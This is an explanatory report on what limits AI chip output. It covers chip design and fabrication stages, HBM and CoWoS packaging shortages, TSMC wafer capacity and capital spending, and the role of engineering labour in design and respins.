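# Human labour and other bottlenecks in making AI chips, and what they mean for AI compute growth

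## What are the stages of making an AI chip, and when is one of them a bottleneck?

An AI chip is a processor for training or running AI models, packaged with its own memory. The best-known kinds are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). The AI compute stock, the total computing power of all AI chips in use, grows only when factories produce more computing power than owners retire. Forecasts of AI progress therefore often include a forecast of chip output.

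Forecasters disagree about what limits AI chip output. Some point to machines, materials and factory space, others to the engineers, technicians and construction workers needed to put the machines to use. To judge between these views, we need to know who does what between a chip's specification and its shipment, and we need a definition of "bottleneck" strict enough to rule some candidates out.

### From specification to shipment

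Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which had largely replaced the company's older chips in production by late 2025, is a useful example. According to the trade site I-Connect007, one Blackwell package contains two large compute dies (single pieces of silicon cut from a wafer) and eight stacks of memory. Peddie reports in *First made-in-USA Blackwell rolls out* that the chip has 208 billion transistors.

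The first stage is design. Engineers turn a specification for the chip's arithmetic speed, memory and power use into a circuit, simulate it to find errors, and lay it out as shapes that a factory can print. Large American companies such as Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom do most of this work (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*). Google designs its TPUs with Broadcom's help, and Amazon's subsidiary Annapurna Labs develops Amazon's Trainium chips with outside partners. Designers reuse existing circuit blocks. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer that makes chips only to other companies' designs, offers a library of about 93,000 of these blocks together with its partners, according to its annual report for 2025. Even with these blocks, a new AI chip takes years to design.

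At tape-out, the designer sends the finished design to the factory. Mask makers then write it onto masks, the patterned plates that a lithography machine uses to print each layer of the chip. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in a keynote that mask making "could easily take a month" (*NVIDIA at COMPUTEX 2025*, 2025). He was promoting software that he said speeds up the computing part of the job 50- to 70-fold.

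A fab is a factory that makes chips on wafers, which are thin discs of silicon 300 mm across. Its machines repeatedly coat, print and etch each wafer to build up layers of transistors and wiring, which takes months. The leading-edge node means the newest generations of this process, currently those named 3 nm and 2 nm. Blackwell uses TSMC's 4NP process, a refinement of the older 5 nm generation. The finest patterns need an extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) scanner, a lithography machine that only the Dutch company ASML makes. Carpinelli and colleagues stress that money is not enough, because a fab costs tens of billions of dollars but also needs hard-to-copy expertise to tune the process until enough of the chips work.

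Meanwhile, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory dies that sit beside the processor and feed it data. Advanced packaging joins the compute dies and the HBM on a shared base, so the stacks must be ready before it begins. TSMC calls its version of advanced packaging CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate).

Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains the research organisation's estimates of chip components, gives a timetable for the stages after a wafer leaves the fab. Testing the wafer and cutting it into dies takes one to four weeks. Packaging, final assembly and final test take about eight more. In its calculations, Epoch AI assumes ten weeks between a finished wafer and the sale of the chip, within a range of eight to fourteen. TSMC and specialists such as the American firm Amkor offer both testing and packaging. Server makers such as Dell and Supermicro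 then build the packaged chips into racks.

The stages can happen far apart. NVIDIA's *The Engines of American-Made Intelligence* reported the first Blackwell wafer from TSMC's fab in Arizona, but I-Connect007 pointed out that such wafers still had to go to Taiwan for packaging because all of TSMC's CoWoS lines were there.

Few firms operate at each step. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, compares several steps using the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of each supplier's percentage market share. A monopoly scores 10,000, and a market split equally among four firms scores 2,500. American competition authorities consider a market highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800.

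| Step | Share of the largest suppliers | Index |
|---|---|---|
| Design software | three firms, 74% | 2,030 |
| AI chips as sold | one firm, about 86% | – |
| Blank silicon wafers | five firms, 90% | – |
| Leading-edge fabrication | Taiwan, 92% | – |
| EUV scanners | ASML, 100% | about 10,000 |
| HBM | one firm, about 57%; three firms hold the whole market | 4,174 |
| CoWoS packaging | TSMC, 90% | 8,100 |

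The figure for Taiwan is based on work from 2021. Epoch AI puts TSMC alone at 85 to 95 per cent of world capacity at 5 nm and below, which suggests that little has changed.

Akimitsu treats a high score in these markets as a sign of a bottleneck, because buyers cannot avoid the supplier. The score is useful for identifying who could shut production down. It doesn't help much in finding what limits production today, because a monopolist may have spare capacity and a market with twenty small suppliers may still run short.

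### Wafers per month, yield and ramp

The industry measures a fab's capacity in wafers per month and prices new capacity on the same basis. DIGITIMES reports that each 1,000 wafers of monthly capacity cost TSMC far more at 2 nm than at 3 nm. TSMC's fabs could process more than 17 million wafers in 2025, or about 1.4 million a month, counting smaller wafers as their 300 mm equivalent. Most of that capacity uses older technology. Epoch AI's median estimates suggest that TSMC shipped roughly 325,000 wafers a month at 3 nm and 5 nm in the last quarter of the year. Packaging capacity is also measured in wafers, but these carry the shared base rather than the processor. Industry reports put CoWoS packaging capacity at 65,000 to 75,000 of these wafers a month at the end of 2025.

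This rate differs from the time one wafer takes to cross the fab, which can be months even when finished wafers leave every day. A stage that takes a long time delays the first chip of a new design and the response to a jump in orders, but its duration doesn't by itself limit monthly output.

Yield is the share of dies or packages that work. Typically 50 to 85 per cent of the dies on an advanced wafer pass their tests, by Epoch AI's account, and large dies do worse than small ones. The mature form of CoWoS succeeds 95 to 99 per cent of the time. To see what this does to output, suppose that a wafer has room for 60 dies, that a chip needs two of them and that 97 per cent of packages work. Then 1,000 wafers give

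1,000 × 60 × (die yield) ÷ 2 × 0.97

working chips. That comes to 14,550 at a die yield of 50 per cent and 24,735 at 85 per cent, or 70 per cent more chips from the same number of wafers. A failure in packaging hurts more than a failure on the wafer, because the bad package takes good dies and expensive memory with it into the scrap.

The ramp is the period in which a new fab or process climbs to full output and good yield. DIGITIMES reports that the 2 nm ramp would probably reduce TSMC's gross margin by 2 to 3 per cent over 2026. A ramp lowers the margin because the company bears the cost of the whole plant from the start but gets few good wafers out of it at first. The announced capacity of new fabs therefore overstates what they deliver early on.

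### Three kinds of human work

People work at every one of these stages, but extra output does not call for extra people at every one.

Some work happens once per design. Architects, circuit designers and the engineers who check their work finish a chip at tape-out, and making more copies adds nothing to their hours. TSMC made 12,682 different products for 534 customers in 2025, and each product needed its own design effort, however many wafers the customer ordered.

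Other people keep a factory running. Technicians repair machines, process engineers track down defects, and other staff run the packaging and test lines. Only this work has to grow roughly in proportion to the number of chips made on existing lines, and automation weakens that link. At TSMC, an automated system carries wafers around the fab and software schedules them onto the machines. The company has more than 90,000 employees, or about 190 wafers of capacity per employee per year. That average includes researchers and salespeople, so it is a poor guide to how many more people TSMC would need to make another 1,000 wafers a month.

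Then there is the work of building new factories and the tools that go into them. Construction crews do part of it, and so do the people at ASML and other toolmakers who assemble the machines and install them. Demand for their hours depends on how fast capacity is growing, whatever its present size. A simple sum puts the three kinds side by side:

L = aD + bQ + cΔK

Here L is the total hours of work in a year, D the number of new designs, Q the number of wafers processed and ΔK the capacity added; a, b and c are the hours that one unit of each takes. Suppose an industry with a capacity of 100 has been adding 10 a year and now wants to add 50. It immediately needs five times as many builders. A year later, it needs about 36 per cent more workers to run its lines than it otherwise would, because its capacity is 150 instead of 110. An industry that can easily staff its existing fabs can therefore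 still run out of people when it tries to expand faster.

### What makes a constraint binding

An input is a binding constraint when a little more of it would raise output now, while more of the other inputs would not. Blackwell's own recipe shows the idea. Leave yield aside and let each chip take two dies, eight stacks of HBM and one slot on the packaging line:

chips = the smallest of (dies ÷ 2), (HBM stacks ÷ 8) and (packaging slots)

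Suppose that one month's supply is 240,000 dies, 800,000 memory stacks and 110,000 packaging slots. That is enough dies for 120,000 chips, enough memory for 100,000 and enough packaging for 110,000, so output is 100,000 chips and memory is the bottleneck. Another 80,000 stacks would raise output to 110,000 chips. Packaging would then be the bottleneck, and any further memory would go unused. Extra dies would not raise output in either case.

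Suppose customers now want 130,000 chips. All three inputs fall short of demand, so all three suppliers can truthfully report a shortage, but only one input is limiting output. Reports that something is scarce, or that an employer cannot fill its vacancies, are therefore not enough to identify the bottleneck.

Spending on an input is no better a guide to whether it is a bottleneck. Epoch AI estimates that the large American designers spent $52.1 billion on AI chip components in 2025, of which $31.5 billion, about 60 per cent, went on HBM. That figure alone doesn't show whether memory was scarce. A cheap input can also halt production. Akimitsu explains this with the standard result that a rise in an input's price raises the cost of the product in proportion to the input's share of that cost. If the share is 1 per cent, doubling the price adds about 1 per cent. Gallium makes up a negligible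 share of the cost of the chips that need it, so its price hardly matters to their makers, but they could not produce those chips without it. Likewise, the share of cost that goes to wages doesn't show whether labour is a bottleneck.

An input can be essential to production without being a bottleneck. Fabs cannot make chips without raw wafers, chemicals, lithographic materials and gases, but TSMC lists supply and demand for these as balanced in 2025, so more of them would not have yielded more chips.

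A long lead time does not by itself make a stage a bottleneck. Amkor had just broken ground on its packaging plant in Arizona in the autumn of 2025, and I-Connect007 expected it to open in 2027 or 2028. Until then, wafers made in Arizona are shipped to Taiwan for packaging, which doesn't reduce the number of chips produced as long as the Taiwanese lines have spare capacity.

People are harder to treat as a separate ingredient in the recipe than memory or machines. A packaging slot includes both a machine and the crew that runs it, so a shortage of crew would look from outside like a shortage of packaging. Engineers can also get more chips from the same inputs by raising yield. In a month when memory is the scarce component, raising packaging yield from 90 to 95 per cent means that 800,000 stacks of HBM give 95,000 working chips instead of 90,000. Real factories can also depart from the fixed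 recipe by replacing one input with another, to some extent.

### Three tests

The most direct way to test whether an input is a bottleneck is to add more of it and see whether output rises. Outsiders can seldom do this, but they can look for parts that pile up or machines that stand idle. Finished dies waiting for memory suggest that memory is the bottleneck, and machines idle for lack of a crew suggest that labour is. Little of this evidence is public. Nvidia and AMD report separate totals for raw materials, half-finished goods and finished goods, but they do not disclose what each total contains. For example, Nvidia reported $8.8 billion of half-finished goods in January 2026, and Epoch AI had to assume, based on how many weeks a chip spends at each step, that about 70 per cent of the units had already reached packaging.

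A second, indirect test is whether the price of one input, or the wage of one group of workers, is rising faster than the rest. Buyers competing for a bottleneck should bid up its price or wage. This test can mislead because long contracts keep prices steady, an employer with few local rivals can keep wages low despite a real shortage, and demand from another industry can raise a price without affecting chip output.

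The third test is how long it would take to get more of the input. A shortage that can be fixed with a few months of hiring will barely affect a forecast to 2030, but one that takes years of building or training to fix will affect the whole forecast. Long lead times matter even for inputs that aren't bottlenecks yet, because growth in the other inputs uses up their spare capacity. Epoch AI estimates that packaging was the tightest component at the end of 2024 and that memory was the tightest a year later.

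## Which inputs have held back AI chip output since 2023?

Advanced packaging held back AI chip output the most until early 2025, and HBM became the main limit during that year. In 2026, leading-edge wafers ran short as well, and packaging became tight again. Epoch AI's estimates are the best public evidence up to the end of 2025. After that, most of the evidence comes from what TSMC's managers told investors and from less reliable reports by unnamed people in the supply chain.

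### How Epoch AI estimates component use

Epoch AI estimates how much of the world's supply of each component went to four American designers: Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon. It starts from the number of AI chips each company sold or used, which it mostly infers from revenue and estimated prices because companies report revenue but not chip counts. It then adds the parts and unfinished chips that Nvidia and AMD hold in stock. Finally, it uses die sizes, yields and memory per chip to calculate how many wafers and how much HBM all this required.

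Epoch AI estimates world supply differently for each component. For processor dies, it divides TSMC's revenue at 3 nm and 5 nm by estimated wafer prices, then scales the result up because TSMC makes only about 90 per cent of such wafers. That gives 3.2 to 3.5 million wafers. For HBM, it uses Micron's public figures for the size of the market, $18 billion in 2024 and $35 billion in 2025. TSMC doesn't publish its packaging capacity, so the figure of 580,000 to 625,000 CoWoS wafers comes from estimates by SemiWiki and TrendForce, which follow the industry. Epoch AI also shifts each supply period back, because a chip takes up fab capacity about 16 weeks before it ships, and packaging capacity and memory about eight weeks before.

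On these estimates, the four designers used over 90 per cent of CoWoS capacity and of HBM supply (by value) in 2025, but only about 12 per cent (roughly 400,000) of 3 nm and 5 nm wafers.

These estimates rely heavily on guesses about yields, prices and stocks, so Epoch AI draws each uncertain figure at random from a plausible range, repeats the calculation many times and reports the median. It leaves out unfinished chips at Google and Amazon, so the shares are probably a little low. However, such errors are unlikely to close the gap between 12 and 90 per cent.

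AI chip designers can buy a high share of a component's supply without that component being the bottleneck. They are almost the only buyers of HBM and CoWoS packaging, so their share would be high even in a glut. The share is more useful for working out where extra supply could come from. A designer that wants more packaging has to wait for new production lines, while one that wants more wafers can try to get some that would otherwise go to a phone maker.

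### Packaging until early 2025, then memory

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) identifies packaging as the first major bottleneck, in late 2024 and early 2025, when the four designers used nearly all of TSMC's CoWoS packaging output. They could not use conventional packaging instead, because it cannot fit enough connections between processor and memory. At the end of 2023, TSMC could process an estimated 13,000 to 16,000 CoWoS wafers a month. It more than doubled that capacity during 2024 but still fell short of demand. TSMC nearly doubled its capacity again in 2025, and the shortage eased.

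By then HBM supply had tightened. The four designers' share of world supply jumped in the first quarter of 2025 and kept rising until they used nearly all of it in the second half of the year. One of the two reasons Epoch AI gives is that new American export controls closed off the Chinese market, where Samsung alone had shipped an estimated 7 million stacks in December 2024. The controls raised the American designers' share but can't have caused their shortage, since they left more memory for those designers.

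The other reason does explain a shortage. The designers were making more chips, and each new chip needed more memory. Nvidia's B300 carries 288 GB of HBM, against 141 GB on the older H200. A million gigabytes is therefore enough for about 7,100 H200s but only 3,500 B300s. (The loss in computing power is smaller, because a B300 is much faster.)

The four designers' spending on components rose from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and HBM accounted for about $20 billion of the increase. Higher spending is weak evidence of a shortage, but other evidence also suggests that HBM was scarce. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that all three HBM makers had effectively sold out. Large customers had reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix, and even for the EUV scanners. They would have little reason to do so if they could simply order enough memory.

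Epoch AI wrote, without naming a source, that the memory shortage was expected to last through 2027. Micron's market figures show that the value of HBM sales nearly doubled between 2024 and 2025, so memory became the bottleneck while supply was growing fast. Memory supply was still a concern in October 2026. According to ServerNews' *TSMC направляет «разведчиков» в США* (2026), which relays a report by The Register, TSMC considers memory shortages when deciding how many new factories to build.

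### Why wafers were a softer limit

TSMC's leading fabs were busy in 2024 and 2025 too, but they also served makers of phones, PCs and networking equipment. Epoch AI argues that AI chip designers could outbid these customers for wafers without waiting for new fabs. To double their wafers, the four designers had to go from 12 to 24 per cent of supply, which would have left everyone else with about 14 per cent fewer. If they had already been using 90 per cent, they could not have doubled their wafers without an increase in total supply.

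AI chip companies may not simply outbid other customers for TSMC's wafers. In April 2026, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said the company does not "play favorites among our customers" (*Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026). In July, he added that it avoids sudden price increases because its customers have to survive (*Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026). AI demand can also free wafers indirectly, by raising memory prices. This makes phones and PCs more expensive, so their makers order fewer processors. Wei confirmed in April that memory prices had softened the phone and PC markets somewhat. However, expensive phones, which are the most likely to need leading-edge wafers, were selling well.

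There is less room left than the 12 per cent figure suggests, because it is an average over two nodes. Most AI chips of 2025, including Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell and Amazon's Trainium2, used versions of the 5 nm process. AMD's MI350 and Google's TPU v7 had moved to 3 nm, and Nvidia's next generation, Rubin, also uses it. AI chips are therefore increasingly competing for 3 nm capacity with the phone processors, car chips and base dies of HBM stacks that TSMC also makes on that node. The 5 nm capacity they free up helps only to the extent that TSMC can convert it to 3 nm.

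A rough calculation gives an idea of how long the room could last. Suppose that AI designers' need for wafers doubles every year from its 2025 level, while supply grows by 25 per cent a year. An analyst on the July call gave that rate for TSMC's 3 nm and 5 nm capacity between 2022 and 2027, and Wei replied that the company's plans had since become bigger. The designers' share would then be:

12% × (2 ÷ 1.25)ⁿ after n years

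That is 19 per cent of supply in 2026, 31 per cent in 2027 and 49 per cent in 2028. In 2030 it would exceed the whole supply. It would do so sooner if only 3 nm supply is counted, and later if 2 nm fabs grow quickly.

TSMC's revenue already reflects part of this shift. High-performance computing, a category that includes AI chips, brought in 61 per cent of revenue in the first quarter of 2026, and phones 26 per cent. In the third quarter the shares were 68 and 21 per cent, according to a Chinese transcript of TSMC's October call (张, 2026, *台积电法说会*). Phone revenue still grew by 10 per cent in that quarter. Phone makers were losing share mainly because AI was growing faster, and there is little sign that they were giving up many wafers.

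AI chips now also compete with data-centre CPUs (ordinary processors) for leading-edge wafers. AI agents, programs that carry out tasks in many steps, need a lot of these CPUs. Wei said in July that TSMC was working with customers to balance wafers between CPUs and AI chips. Some of the wafers that the AI industry takes from phones will therefore be used for CPUs instead of AI chips.

### Wafers run short in 2026

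On the April call, a JPMorgan analyst told Wei that TSMC's customers called wafers their biggest constraint. Wei did not dispute this and expected supply to stay very tight. In July, another analyst said he and his colleagues assumed that demand at 3 nm and below was 30 to 50 per cent above what TSMC could supply, and asked whether the true figure was much larger. Wei declined to give a number but called it "a very big gap". UDN's *台積：獲利能力沒上限 AI供需缺口仍大將全力擴產* (2026) reported from the October call that the gap was still large.

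TSMC has responded by spending more. In January it planned capital spending of $52 to 56 billion for 2026. It raised this to $60 to 64 billion in July and kept that range in October. It spent $101 billion over the previous three years combined. Advanced processes get 70 to 80 per cent of the 2026 budget, and packaging, testing, mask making and other items share 10 to 20 per cent. Some of the increase covers higher tool prices instead of adding capacity. Wei gave tool inflation as the second reason for the increase, after demand.

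The company spent $40.6 billion in the first three quarters, so it would have to spend at least $19.4 billion in the fourth to reach its range. It spent no more than $15.7 billion in any of the first three. Late tool deliveries could explain this, but so could the ordinary timing of payments. For 2027, 张 cites forecasts of $85 billion from Goldman Sachs and $90 billion from UBS, and an average of $75 billion in a Bloomberg survey.

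In October Wei said that TSMC had nearly 20 factories under way. It will build 13 of them in Taiwan over the next few years and another five or six overseas, counting both leading-edge fabs and packaging plants. TSMC normally stops adding capacity to a node once it reaches its target, but it has made an exception for 3 nm:

| New 3 nm fab | Planned start of volume production |
|---|---|
| Tainan, Taiwan (first) | first half of 2027 |
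| Arizona (the site's second fab) | third quarter of 2027 |
| Tainan, Taiwan (second, announced in October 2026) | first half of 2028 |
| Japan (the site's second fab) | 2028 |

TSMC's newer 2 nm process entered volume production at the end of 2025 and brought in 8 per cent of the company's wafer revenue in the third quarter of 2026. TSMC expects annual 2 nm capacity to more than double in 2027. If phone makers move to 2 nm, that could free up 3 nm wafers for AI chip designers who have not yet made the move.

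None of this will quickly add many wafers. Wei told analysts in April that a new fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two to ramp up, so a fab begun in 2026 would reach full output between 2029 and 2031. Meanwhile, TSMC is converting 5 nm tools to 3 nm, moving work between nodes and trying to get more wafers from its existing fabs.

The size of the shortage also depends on how much capacity TSMC chose to build some years ago, and its managers are cautious about expanding. Wei said in July that he believed what every customer told him about its needs, but that "all the truth together is not a truth". TSMC therefore makes its own forecast, and it has sent teams to check construction and power supply at American data centres so that its chips don't end up in storage. A manufacturer that fears idle fabs will build less than its customers ask for, even if it can get every machine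 and worker it wants, so part of the gap in 2026 may come from TSMC's caution.

### Packaging tightens again

The easing of 2025 did not last. In July Wei said of TSMC's packaging capacity that "now it limits my customers' growth". He also welcomed Intel's rival technology, EMIB-T, saying that more packaging elsewhere would help TSMC sell more wafers. This is unusually good evidence of a bottleneck, because a manager has little reason to welcome a competitor unless his own customers are short of what it supplies. By his account, packaging was limiting at least those customers whose dies were ready. NOWnews' *台積電法說／魏哲家放話拿下全部生意* (2026) reports that Wei told investors in October that CoWoS was still short even though TSMC adds a lot of capacity every year.

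This seems to conflict with customers' statements that wafers are their biggest constraint, but both can be true if different designers lack different things, or if the bottleneck moves within the year. Wei described such shifts when he said that TSMC buys whichever tools are the bottleneck at the time, sometimes for the fabs and sometimes for packaging. Chen (2026), in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight*, reported in September that all three were in short supply. Supply-chain sources told her that Nvidia and Apple still held most of the capacity and that Amazon had recently gained some at 3 nm.

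All the CoWoS capacity figures are outside estimates. Epoch AI uses the figures up to 2025. Those for later years come from Taiwan's China Times, which cited supply-chain sources, as reported by Asianet Newsable (2026).

| Date | CoWoS wafers per month | Growth since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | 13,000–16,000 | – |
| End of 2024 | 35,000–40,000 | about 2.6 times |
| End of 2025 | 65,000–75,000 | about 1.9 times |
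| 2026 | over 130,000 | about 1.9 times |
| 2027 | over 200,000 | about 1.5 times |

The number of packages will grow more slowly than the number of wafers, because packages are getting bigger. TSMC now makes packages the size of five reticles (a reticle is the largest area a lithography machine can print in one exposure) and is developing packages the size of nine and fourteen. Moving from five reticles to nine would cut the number of packages per wafer by almost half, though each package would hold more silicon.

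The China Times estimates stop at 2027, and the information for 2028 is mostly other suppliers' plans. A joint venture in Singapore between Powertech and Broadcom could start production that year, according to a syndicated report on NDTV. Powertech, a Taiwanese packaging firm, plans to invest $400 million in it. The firm uses large rectangular panels instead of round wafers, which wastes less material when packages are big. TSMC built a pilot line for a similar method in 2026 and expected production a couple of years later.

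Prices are rising too. The China Times sources said that TSMC was preparing to charge 10 to 20 per cent more for CoWoS as demand spread from GPUs to server CPUs and custom AI chips. That increase is modest for a supplier whose customers have few alternatives, and it probably understates the scarcity, given how TSMC says it sets prices. Memory makers seem to have been less restrained. In July, Wei joked that he was jealous of a memory company's gross margin of 86 per cent, when TSMC's was about 68 per cent.

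Some customers now pay for their suppliers' expansion. NDTV reports that, according to an unnamed industry executive, Nvidia was providing billions of dollars to expand CoWoS packaging at SPIL, a subsidiary of Taiwan's ASE. Nvidia did not respond to a request for comment, and ASE declined to comment. AMD has announced more than $10 billion of investments across Taiwan's chip industry, including partnerships with packaging firms. Its chief executive, Lisa Su, said in October that "we do need more capacity overall".

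### What the firms name as the cause

TSMC's managers talk mostly about buildings and machines. In April, an analyst suggested that the company was being held back by a shortage of cleanroom space, the dust-free halls where a fab's machines stand. Wei replied that TSMC was speeding up both its cleanrooms and its tool purchases, and that it wanted builders and toolmakers to bring their schedules forward. In July, the finance chief, Wendell Huang, said that TSMC foresaw no bottlenecks to its expansion because it works with toolmakers well in advance. By October, according to 张's transcript, he was describing equipment supply as tight.

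The causes in packaging and memory look similar. Nvidia's money for SPIL is for factory space and equipment, according to the same executive, and the offers to SK Hynix were for production lines and EUV scanners. Wei also mentioned a shortage of testers, the machines that check finished chips, because some new products need more testing.

Materials and power in Taiwan have not limited chip output so far, though both are risks. In April, during a crisis in the Middle East, TSMC expected to pay more for some chemicals and gases but foresaw no near-term effect on its operations. It had stockpiles and several suppliers for gases such as helium, and Taiwan's government said it had secured enough natural gas until at least May. In October, Observer's *Chipmaking Titan C.C. Wei Eyes Texas as TSMC’s A.I. Demand Surges* (2026) cited a Reuters report that TSMC was looking into equipment with fewer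 rare-earth components, in case China restricts exports. Electricity matters more for customers, because a data centre without power can't use the chips it has ordered.

On the April and July calls, neither Wei nor Huang blamed a shortage of workers. TSMC also expanded CoWoS packaging almost fivefold in two years, which it could hardly have done without enough people to staff the lines. But nobody on the calls asked about staffing, and a shortage of workers could contribute to the causes that the managers did name. A cleanroom may be late because the builders are short of electricians, and a toolmaker may deliver late because it is short of people to assemble and install its machines. Ramping up a finished fab, which takes one to two years, also requires a great deal of work by engineers.

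## Does the supply of chip designers limit how many chips are made?

The supply of designers has little effect on how many AI chips factories make in a given year, because a fab can make millions of copies of a single design. It does limit how often better chips appear and how many different chips exist. This matters for AI compute, which depends on the power of each chip as well as the number of chips. A design flaw can also reduce output for a few months, as one in Nvidia's Blackwell may have done in 2024.

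### From architecture to repaired silicon

Design begins with the architecture. A small group decides how many arithmetic units the chip will have, which number formats those units will handle, how much memory will sit close to them and how data will move between the dies. The group tests its ideas in software models, because mistakes in the architecture are the hardest to undo.

Logic designers then describe the circuit in code that specifies what each part does at every tick of the chip's clock. Software turns this code into a network of logic gates.

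Verification means checking that the code does what the architects intended. Engineers run test programs in simulation, prove some properties mathematically and load the design onto special hardware that imitates the chip much faster than ordinary simulation. Siemens (2026), which sells such hardware, claims to have captured trillions of clock cycles of Nvidia designs within days. A finished chip running at 2 GHz completes a trillion cycles in just over eight minutes, so even several trillion cover less than an hour of real use.

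In physical layout, engineers use software to place the gates and memory blocks on the die and route the wires between them. They check that signals arrive on time, that no part overheats and that the fab can print the result. They then send the finished design off for mask-making, a step called tape-out. A set of masks at 3 nm costs tens of millions of dollars, according to Siemens' *Why First-Silicon Success Is Getting Harder for System Companies*, so a mistake that reaches this stage is expensive.

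Some months later the first chips come back, and engineers test them in the laboratory. They can work around some errors in software. Other errors need a respin, which means a corrected design, new masks and another manufacturing run. If the error is only in the upper layers of wiring, the designer can replace just the masks for those layers and leave the transistors unchanged. This saves time because the fab can finish wafers it has already partly processed.

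### People, time and money

Nvidia doesn't publish the team size or cost of any single chip, but its filings imply an upper limit on team size. NVIDIA's *Proxy Statement for the 2026 Annual Meeting of Stockholders* (2026), which includes the annual report, puts the workforce at about 42,000 in January 2026, with 31,000 in research and development. More than half of the company's engineers work on software. That leaves at most about 15,500 people for hardware, who design gaming chips, CPUs, car processors and networking equipment as well as AI chips.

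Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang said in October 2024 that a Blackwell computer needed seven types of chip, all designed from scratch and all brought into production at the same time, according to a Reuters report carried by TechCentral.

Nvidia spent $18.5 billion on research and development in the year to January 2026, according to *NVIDIA Corporation — Consolidated Financial Statements*. In the following quarter it spent $6.3 billion, 58 per cent more than in the same quarter a year earlier (NVIDIA's *Quarterly Report on Form 10-Q*, 2026). This money pays for software developers and rented computing power as well as chip designers.

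There is less public information on how long the work takes. A supplier told SemiWiki that a new chip takes two to three years from concept to first samples and another 12 to 18 months to reach production, with more than $100 million spent before production starts. These figures are for new chips in general, and a leading AI chip probably costs far more. Nvidia aims to complete a new data-centre platform every year. If each takes three to four and a half years, the company must have three to five in progress at once.

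Most chip projects are much smaller. Siemens and the Wilson Research Group survey the industry every two years, and in an earlier edition the average project peaked at about 12 design engineers and a similar number of verification engineers, according to SemiWiki. Between 2007 and 2022, the number of design engineers on an average project grew by 2.7 per cent a year and the number of verification engineers by 6.2 per cent, according to Siemens' *Part 8*, an instalment of its report on the 2022 survey. At those rates, the number of designers grew about 1.5-fold over the 15 years and the number of verification engineers about 2.5-fold. By 2022 the average project had roughly one verification engineer per designer, but processor projects often had five per designer. Designers also spent 49 per cent of their own time on verification.

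### Why the first chips so often need repair

All this checking doesn't prevent respins. From 2010 to 2020, between 30 and 33 per cent of projects in the survey achieved first-silicon success, meaning that the chip went into production without a respin, apart from a dip to 26 per cent in 2018 (Verification Academy's *Redefining Static and Formal Verification*). The rate fell to 24 per cent in the 2022 survey and 14 per cent in the 2024 survey, when 75 per cent of projects were also behind schedule (Semiconductor Engineering's *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets*). In 2026 it was 5 per cent, according to Siemens' *The 2026 Functional Verification Study*.

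The size of the fall is uncertain. Siemens EDA's *2026 Functional Verification Study*, a summary from Siemens's chip-design software division, includes 320 participants who worked on custom chips, so 5 per cent is about 16 of them. In 2024 the organisers changed how they recruit participants, which makes comparisons with earlier years unreliable. The 2024 and 2026 surveys used the same method, but people working on CPUs, GPUs and AI accelerators were especially well represented in 2026, and their chips are among the hardest to get right. A respin also isn't always a failure. An executive at Synopsys, which makes design software, told Semiconductor Engineering that some large chipmakers plan for as many as four respins.

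Semiconductor Engineering partly blames a shortage of engineers, reporting that firms would normally hire more people to cope with complexity but can't find them. Harry Foster, who runs the survey at Siemens, asked in the same article where anyone would "find the bodies", but in 2026 he warned against any single explanation, including a lack of verification engineers. Siemens EDA's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) describes how a product can fail even when each block of the chip passes its tests, because firmware, workloads and power management interact in ways that no team had checked. More staff would help with this only if they understood the whole system.

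Designers' experience seems to matter as well as their number. Foster wrote in 2025 that the decline was especially marked among companies that used to buy chips and now design their own, including the large cloud companies. He argued that they hire excellent engineers but lack the older firms' knowledge of which rare cases ruin a project. People learn this tacit knowledge by doing and can't fully write it down, and a company can't build it up quickly by recruiting. This may be one reason Google and Amazon develop their AI chips with outside partners.

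### One design, many copies

Because extra copies of a chip take no extra design work, output can grow much faster than spending on design, as Nvidia's accounts show:

| Year to January | Research and development | Cost of revenue | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $8.7 billion | $16.6 billion | $60.9 billion |
| 2025 | $12.9 billion | $32.6 billion | $130.5 billion |
| 2026 | $18.5 billion | $62.5 billion | $215.9 billion |

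Nvidia's cost of revenue, which is largely what it pays suppliers to make its products, rose 3.8-fold in two years, while its research spending rose 2.1-fold. Much of the added research spending paid for future products, so most of it was not needed to make more copies of existing ones.

The supply of designers affects the variety of chips much more than the number made. Matt Graham of Cadence, another maker of design software, told Semiconductor Engineering that some companies had gone from one chip every 18 months to four or five a year, and that "no one is staffing up" to match. A shortage of designers therefore hurts a company that wants its own AI chip more than one that buys Nvidia's. It could also preserve Nvidia's lead by keeping rival designs off the market, but the wafers those rivals would have used could still go into Nvidia's chips.

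Design also affects how much computing power the factories' output contains:

compute made per year = wafers × working chips per wafer × computing power per chip

A new design that does 30 per cent more computing per wafer adds as much compute as 30 per cent more wafers. Suppose wafer supply grows by 25 per cent a year and each generation of chips doubles the computing power per wafer. With a new generation every year, compute output grows 2.5-fold a year. If a shortage of designers means a new generation comes only every two years, output grows 1.8-fold a year from the same number of wafers. Real generations differ widely in how much they improve, and part of each improvement comes from the fab's process. Still, a forecast that ignores designers because they don't limit the number of chips would miss this effect.

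### When a faulty design holds up the factory

The main exception is when a factory has reserved capacity for a design that isn't ready. In August 2024, Fortune (2024), citing The Information, reported that design flaws would delay Nvidia's Blackwell chips by three months or more. According to DatacenterDynamics, which drew on the same report, TSMC had found a problem in the die that connects two Blackwell GPUs and would have to leave production lines idle until Nvidia fixed it. Google alone had reportedly ordered more than 400,000 of the affected chips.

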